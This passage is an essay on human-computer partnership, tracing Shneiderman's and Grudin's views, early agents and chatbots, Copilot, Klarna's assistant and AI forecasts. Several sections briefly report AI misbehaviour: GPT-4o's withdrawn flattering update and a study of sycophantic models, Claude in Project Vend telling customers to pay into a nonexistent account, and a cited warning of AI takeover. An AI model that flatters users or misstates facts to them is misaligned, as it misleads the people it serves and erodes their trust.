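Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks software should remain a tool. At CHI in 2017, he joined Farooq, Grudin, Pattie Maes and Xiangshi Ren on the panel *Human Computer Integration versus Powerful Tools*. The panelists discussed whether integration might weaken people's control and their confidence in their own abilities, and make machines less predictable. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants high levels of both.

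If that is possible, people can get the benefits of automation without giving up control. TurboTax seems to support Shneiderman, since it does all the arithmetic yet lets the user skip the questions and fill in the forms directly. One could call the program a very good tool without leaving out much.

The argument works less well for Arya's alarm, which would have to wake her to ask permission to ring early. She has to control it through rules she sets beforehand and changes she can make afterwards. This is still control, but it differs from steering and depends on her having thought about the weather in advance. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems (2021)* suggests that both camps can agree on human-controlled AI as a goal. They probably can, but mainly because the phrase leaves open whether a person has to approve each action before it happens.

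Another objection is that "collaboration" is the wrong word. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the debate, quotes a 2023 article by Sarkar, who points out that nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer. Sarkar would call AI a collaborator only if it behaved like a human one in all important respects. Critics reply that this confuses a teammate of humans with a human teammate. Their reply seems right, since a sheepdog can work with a shepherd without being much like one. The hammer is also a poor comparison here, because it does nothing until someone swings it, and Grudin's whole case rests on software that acts without waiting for a user's command.

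Gerhard Fischer of the University of Colorado, in *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans* (2022), distinguishes adaptive systems, which change their own behavior using a model of the user, from adaptable ones, which users change themselves. Adaptive systems take little effort to use, but people lose control and may not understand why the systems behave as they do. Adaptable systems keep people in charge but require a lot of work and learning. Fischer prefers to strengthen people's own abilities, and admits that this has drawbacks too, such as overreliance and the loss of skills. So people can come to depend even on something called a tool. For example, a driver who chooses every destination may still stop learning the streets because of a navigation system.

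*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) proposes "thought partners" that explicitly model their human collaborator as someone with beliefs, goals and limited mental resources, and that people can understand in turn. This could make software more considerate but also harder to predict, because its behavior would depend on a model of the user that the user may never see. Shneiderman's demand for predictability is strongest here, and meeting it requires the machine's reasoning to be understandable as well as its guesses to be accurate.

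The argument has continued in much the same terms. Maes, Ren and Shneiderman returned in 2021 for another panel, *Designing AI to Work with or for People* (Wang, Maes and colleagues), on whether "supertool" or "collaborator" was the better metaphor.

### Who is in charge, and who has something to lose

Griffith and Greitzer (2008), in *Neo-Symbiosis*, accept the partnership but want the human to hold a "superordinate position". They present this as a correction to Licklider, whose vision they say suggested a relationship between equals. But Licklider had already left the goals and the final judgment to people, and he wrote that the computer would have a "clearly secondary status" in tasks such as diagnosis. The real difference is that he said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", while neo-symbiosis has no such time limit.

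In *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis* (*Weizenbaum Journal*, December 2024), Stockman also puts people first. Stockman compares Licklider's hopes with Microsoft's marketing for Copilot, an AI assistant that searches, summarizes and drafts text. The two match closely, since Microsoft promises that Copilot will take over the clerical work that filled 85 percent of Licklider's thinking time, and people can give it instructions in ordinary language.

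Stockman is more worried about responsibility. A Microsoft training module proposes using Copilot to write a job description, draft interview questions, analyze résumés and recommend candidates. A person still makes the hiring decision, but by then the software has shaped nearly everything that person sees. This is a serious problem for any arrangement that relies on a human to make the final decision, because that person needs enough time and independent information to disagree.

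Stockman also asks what the machine gains from the partnership. The fig tree and the insect both get something they need, and the husband in Farooq and Grudin's kitchen will eat the stir-fry. Stockman answers that people's prompts help train the system, which then serves them better, although Microsoft says it doesn't train its models on business and education accounts. But unless software has interests of its own, better performance doesn't benefit it, any more than sharpening benefits a knife. The gain goes to the company that sells the software, and Stockman warns that the process can reduce people to data.

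Grudin can reasonably reply that a partner, in his sense, needs only to take initiative and respond to the other side. The alarm works just as well if it doesn't care whether Arya gets to her meeting. But human partnerships work partly because both people have something at stake. The husband has a reason to check the use-by dates carefully because a mistake would make him ill too, and his wife knows this. A tax program never pays a penalty for a bad return. Any pressure to get the return right comes through Intuit, which could lose customers, but whose interests only partly overlap with the taxpayer's. People deciding how far to trust a digital partner would do well to ask what its owner loses when it makes a mistake.

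## Intelligent agents: the record, the forecasts and the outcome

Researchers had been trying to build software partners for decades before Grudin used the word "partner", and most of the attempts he records were disappointing.

### Early agents

In 1977 Daniel Bobrow, Donald Norman, Terry Winograd and others described GUS, a program that acted as a travel agent. A client typed requests in English, and GUS filled in a frame, a form with blanks for the destination, dates and flights, and asked for any missing details. It could handle only a simple return trip to one city in California. Grudin, who still recommended the paper in 2009, credits it with showing how hard it would be to make computers understand language. The group had begun before the AI winter of the 1970s and later broke up, and Grudin thinks its findings may have contributed to that winter.

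AI Corp's product Intellect let people question a database in ordinary English instead of a formal query language, but few people chose to use it. The American and British governments paid for research on the human factors of speech systems and expert systems, but Grudin says this mostly failed to increase their use.

Douglas Lenat's CYC, begun at MCC in 1984, was far more ambitious. Lenat planned to write down enough everyday knowledge, as logical rules, for the machine to continue learning on its own, and he promised to reach that point within ten years. In 1994 the machine still couldn't learn on its own. The project left MCC at about that time and became a company, Cycorp, whose staff kept adding rules by hand for decades.

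In the 1990s some researchers tried building agents for smaller jobs on ordinary computers. Pattie Maes at MIT built agents that watched how a person sorted email or scheduled meetings, then offered to take over once they had enough examples. She and Upendra Shardanand also built a program that recommended music by finding people with similar taste. Recommenders appeared in commercial products during the Internet boom, and Grudin notes that some survived the crash.

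Eric Horvitz of Microsoft studied when an agent should act. His 1999 paper on mixed initiative describes LookOut, a program that read an email and estimated the probability that its user wanted to schedule a meeting. In a simplified version of his reasoning, a wanted action benefits the user by B, an unwanted one harms the user by C, and doing nothing has a value of zero. If the probability that the user wants the action is p, the expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive only when p is greater than C/(B + C). So if an unwanted appointment does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when p is above 75%. When p is lower, the program can ask the user, because a question annoys people less than a mistake does.

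This may also explain why recommenders lasted. A bad song suggestion does almost no harm, so a recommender can be wrong often and still be worth having, unlike an agent that books flights.

### The chatbot boom

In his *Computer* magazine article *ChatGPT and Chat History*, Grudin (2023) sorts conversational agents by what they cover and how long people talk to them.

| Agent | Coverage | Typical session | Examples |
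|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent assistant | Broad, shallow | 1–3 exchanges | Siri, Alexa |
| Task-focused chatbot | Narrow, deep | 3–7 exchanges | Domino's pizza-ordering bot |
| Virtual companion | Broad, deep | 10 to hundreds of exchanges | Eliza, Zo, Replika, ChatGPT |

Apple's Siri caused a sensation in 2011, and competitors rushed out their own assistants. Within a few years the assistants had plateaued. They could set alarms, play music and report the weather, but they weren't good at selling things, and Amazon lost a great deal of money on Alexa.

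Developers then tried to handle single tasks in more depth. In August 2015 Facebook announced M, a chatbot that would arrange travel, the task GUS was built for, and also make purchases and book restaurants. Within months Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and others had released tools for building chatbots. The consulting firm Gartner predicted that by 2021 more than half of enterprises would spend more each year on bots than on traditional mobile apps. By the end of 2017 the companies that hosted chatbots reported about a million of them worldwide.

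Facebook's M always relied on staff to complete tasks when something unusual came up. Facebook hoped to study these exceptions and automate them one by one, but there were too many. The company shut M down in January 2018, months after releasing it to a small number of users.

*Chatbots, Humbots, and the Quest for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by Grudin and Richard Jacques, reported that developers had built hundreds of thousands of chatbots but had found it harder than they expected to make one that succeeded at anything non-trivial. Some had turned to the humbot, a team in which a chatbot takes the routine queries and a person takes the difficult ones. *Conversational agents*, a workshop proposal from the same year by Jacques, Gerber and colleagues including Grudin, said that the boom had led to a wave of research, more development and "some use".

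Many companies wanted chatbots to replace employees, but humbots still need people. Grudin describes a customer who had built a chatbot to replace low-paid employees and was unhappy to learn that it needed people in reserve and highly paid engineers to maintain it. Grudin and what he calls a strong team built their own chatbot in 2018, and it also failed.

Companion chatbots had different problems. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 after 16 hours because organized trolls had gotten it to say unacceptable things. Its successor, Zo, had over a million users and lasted two and a half years, with staff monitoring it around the clock. People who had the longest conversations with Zo tended to stop using it soonest. Grudin suspects this was because Zo remembered nothing the day after they confided in it.

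Grudin sees a pattern in all this. Agents enter explosively, then plateau, improving slightly but never producing the expected revenue. He compares it to a gold rush in which shopkeepers did better than most miners, because companies that sold chatbot tools often outlasted the chatbots.

The pattern is real, but it has more than one cause. M failed because the software couldn't do the job. Grudin also describes three chatbots that did their jobs well, "even brilliantly", and closed anyway. An airline retired its check-in assistant, which had the persona of a young woman, because customers directed so much sexual abuse at it. Another chatbot gained customers too slowly to pay its team, and the third never found a large enough market. Better AI might have saved M, but it isn't obvious that it would have saved the other three. Grudin admits that the evidence is partly anecdotal, because companies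 seldom discuss chatbots they have abandoned.

### Grudin since ChatGPT

The 2023 article is Grudin's fullest statement on large language models. He wrote it that March, as OpenAI was releasing GPT-4. He agreed that the new systems were unprecedented, but wanted to know which of the old pressures still applied. The next month he taught a course at CHI, *HCI History and Today's Opportunities: What We Anticipated, What We Did Not*, and in 2024 he taught another with Donald Brinkman on the path to generative AI. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) returns to the experience with Zo and to people's many motives for talking to conversational agents.

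Some of the doubts in the 2023 article are already out of date. Grudin saw little evidence that anyone could profit from online conversation. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualized revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. That isn't profit, but no earlier chatbot brought in nearly as much revenue. Grudin also pointed out that a language model has no model of the person using it, so people would have to describe themselves again in every conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to a user's past chats.

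A related warning has held up better. Grudin expected people to become wary once they realized that others could obtain their conversations with a bot through the courts. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats as possible evidence in a copyright suit by *The New York Times*.

### Competence outside a narrow focus

On page 100, in a passage that UXPA reprinted, Grudin warns about software failing outside a narrow focus. The warning fairly described the chatbots he had been watching in 2017, but it is no longer true of the leading models. A single one can translate a letter, write a program and work on a research problem in mathematics.

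But their competence still doesn't carry over from one task to another as a person's would. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes letting its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests and refused attempts to make it misbehave. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. Any model of that generation could have explained what a profit margin was, but a human shopkeeper who could explain it would almost certainly have taken the $100.

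In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models had largely stopped losing money. Employees could still talk them into strange plans, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which American law has banned since 1958. Models have improved a lot since then, so these mistakes are weak evidence of what a model would do today. They are better evidence that skill at a hard task doesn't guarantee skill at a related, easier one.

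Grudin's advice to learn what people expect of partners therefore matters more than it did in 2017. *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2026) cites research showing that people write poor instructions for language models because they expect the models to respond as a person would. The limits of a pizza-ordering bot are obvious within a minute, but a general model answers nearly everything fluently. Grudin noted in 2023 that learning where such a model is likely to make things up takes sophistication.

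### Owners and users

Grudin's other warning on page 100 was that a software partner has to balance the interests of its owner and its users. The companion app Replika faced this problem in early 2023. According to Grudin, it had been charging for erotic roleplay when Italy banned the app, partly for failing to check users' ages. Replika shut the feature down, which distressed people who felt their well-being depended on it.

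Flattery is a subtler case. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of releasing it, because it praised people and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair it. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again.

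The conflict is partly between what users want now and what is good for them later. People like being told they are right, and the owner benefits when they come back, so both are satisfied in the short run. But a month later, the user still hasn't made up with a friend. Grudin hoped extra knowledge would help with such trade-offs, but it could easily make this one worse, since a model with information about what someone wants to hear can flatter them more effectively.

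Advertising is closer to the conflict Grudin had in mind. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States, and promised that they wouldn't influence the answers. Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, someone who asks ChatGPT which mattress to buy is now taking advice from a company that mattress makers can pay. Grudin observed in 2023 that Zo, though charming, was never a trusted adviser on purchases. Many people do trust ChatGPT, which is largely why it is useful to advertisers.

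### Who takes the hard queries

In 2017 Gartner predicted that chatbots would power 85% of customer service interactions by 2022, one of the forecasts Grudin later called "hopelessly exaggerated". In March 2025 it predicted that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person, and that by 2027 half of the organizations planning to cut their service staff substantially would abandon those plans. Both 2025 predictions could come true if the remaining issues take up most of the work, which is roughly what Grudin and Jacques would have expected.

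Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known test. In early 2024 it reported that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Yet by late 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700.

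Klarna ended up with a humbot, but its software does far more than the chatbots of 2016 could. The boundary between the work software does and the work left to people has moved a long way since M, and nothing suggests it has stopped moving. Some of the work left to people may not be hard. For example, a customer whose payment has gone missing may want a person who can take responsibility, even if the software already has the right answer.

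The team can also be formed with people answering every query and the software advising them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced such a tool. With it, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Beginners gained most, while the most experienced agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. The tool used an early language model, so a current one might help experts more. Still, the people best qualified for hard queries gained least from working with the machine, which fits poorly with the humbot idea.

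### How long the partnership lasts

Farooq and Grudin ended their 2016 essay by saying that the Singularity "has receded ever further into the future" and that the partnership might last as long as Licklider's upper figure of 500 years. The passage is partly a joke, since it goes on to imagine a resistance movement thawing people out of cryogenic storage, but its claim about forecasts was accurate. The deadlines of 1980 and 1985 had passed without the predicted machines, and Grudin reported that in 1999 Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec estimated another 30 to 40 years.

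The period in that last estimate, 2029 to 2039, hasn't arrived yet. The predicted dates have also stopped moving further into the future. *Forbes Australia* reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

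Three years was also the low end of Minsky's forecast in 1970, and Grudin's history is a good reason to be suspicious of that number. But the evidence is much stronger now. The *Life* article that quoted Minsky was about Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes around a few rooms. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

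The proof began as something Licklider would have recognized, with Alpöge guiding the approach, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", Alpöge said in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Licklider had also left it to people to judge the results. At 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, the proof was too long for anyone to judge by reading. People still chose which checks to run and decided that they were sufficient.

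A single proof can't show how long people will remain useful, and experiments on human-AI teams suggest that it depends on who is better at the task. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Teams tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, perhaps because people overruled good advice. If that holds for stronger models, a human partner will become a handicap on more tasks as AI improves. However, most of these experiments had the person and the AI work on the same decision, and people may remain useful for longer in long projects where the work is divided.

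In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject the assumption that AI must develop toward replacing people. They argue that researchers can choose to build systems that make teams of people and models more capable. They also argue that trying to automate all labor is unpromising, both technically and economically, and that too much AI research goes into it. They trace their view partly to HCI. Their argument for partnership is better than the one Farooq and Grudin drew from failed forecasts, because it doesn't depend on machines staying weak.

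The partnership requires someone to keep paying the people in it. Companies will do so out of self-interest when people contribute knowledge or judgment that the software lacks. If people contribute only accountability, by signing off on decisions the machine makes better than they do, the partnership could last as long as the law requires it without resembling what Licklider meant by symbiosis.
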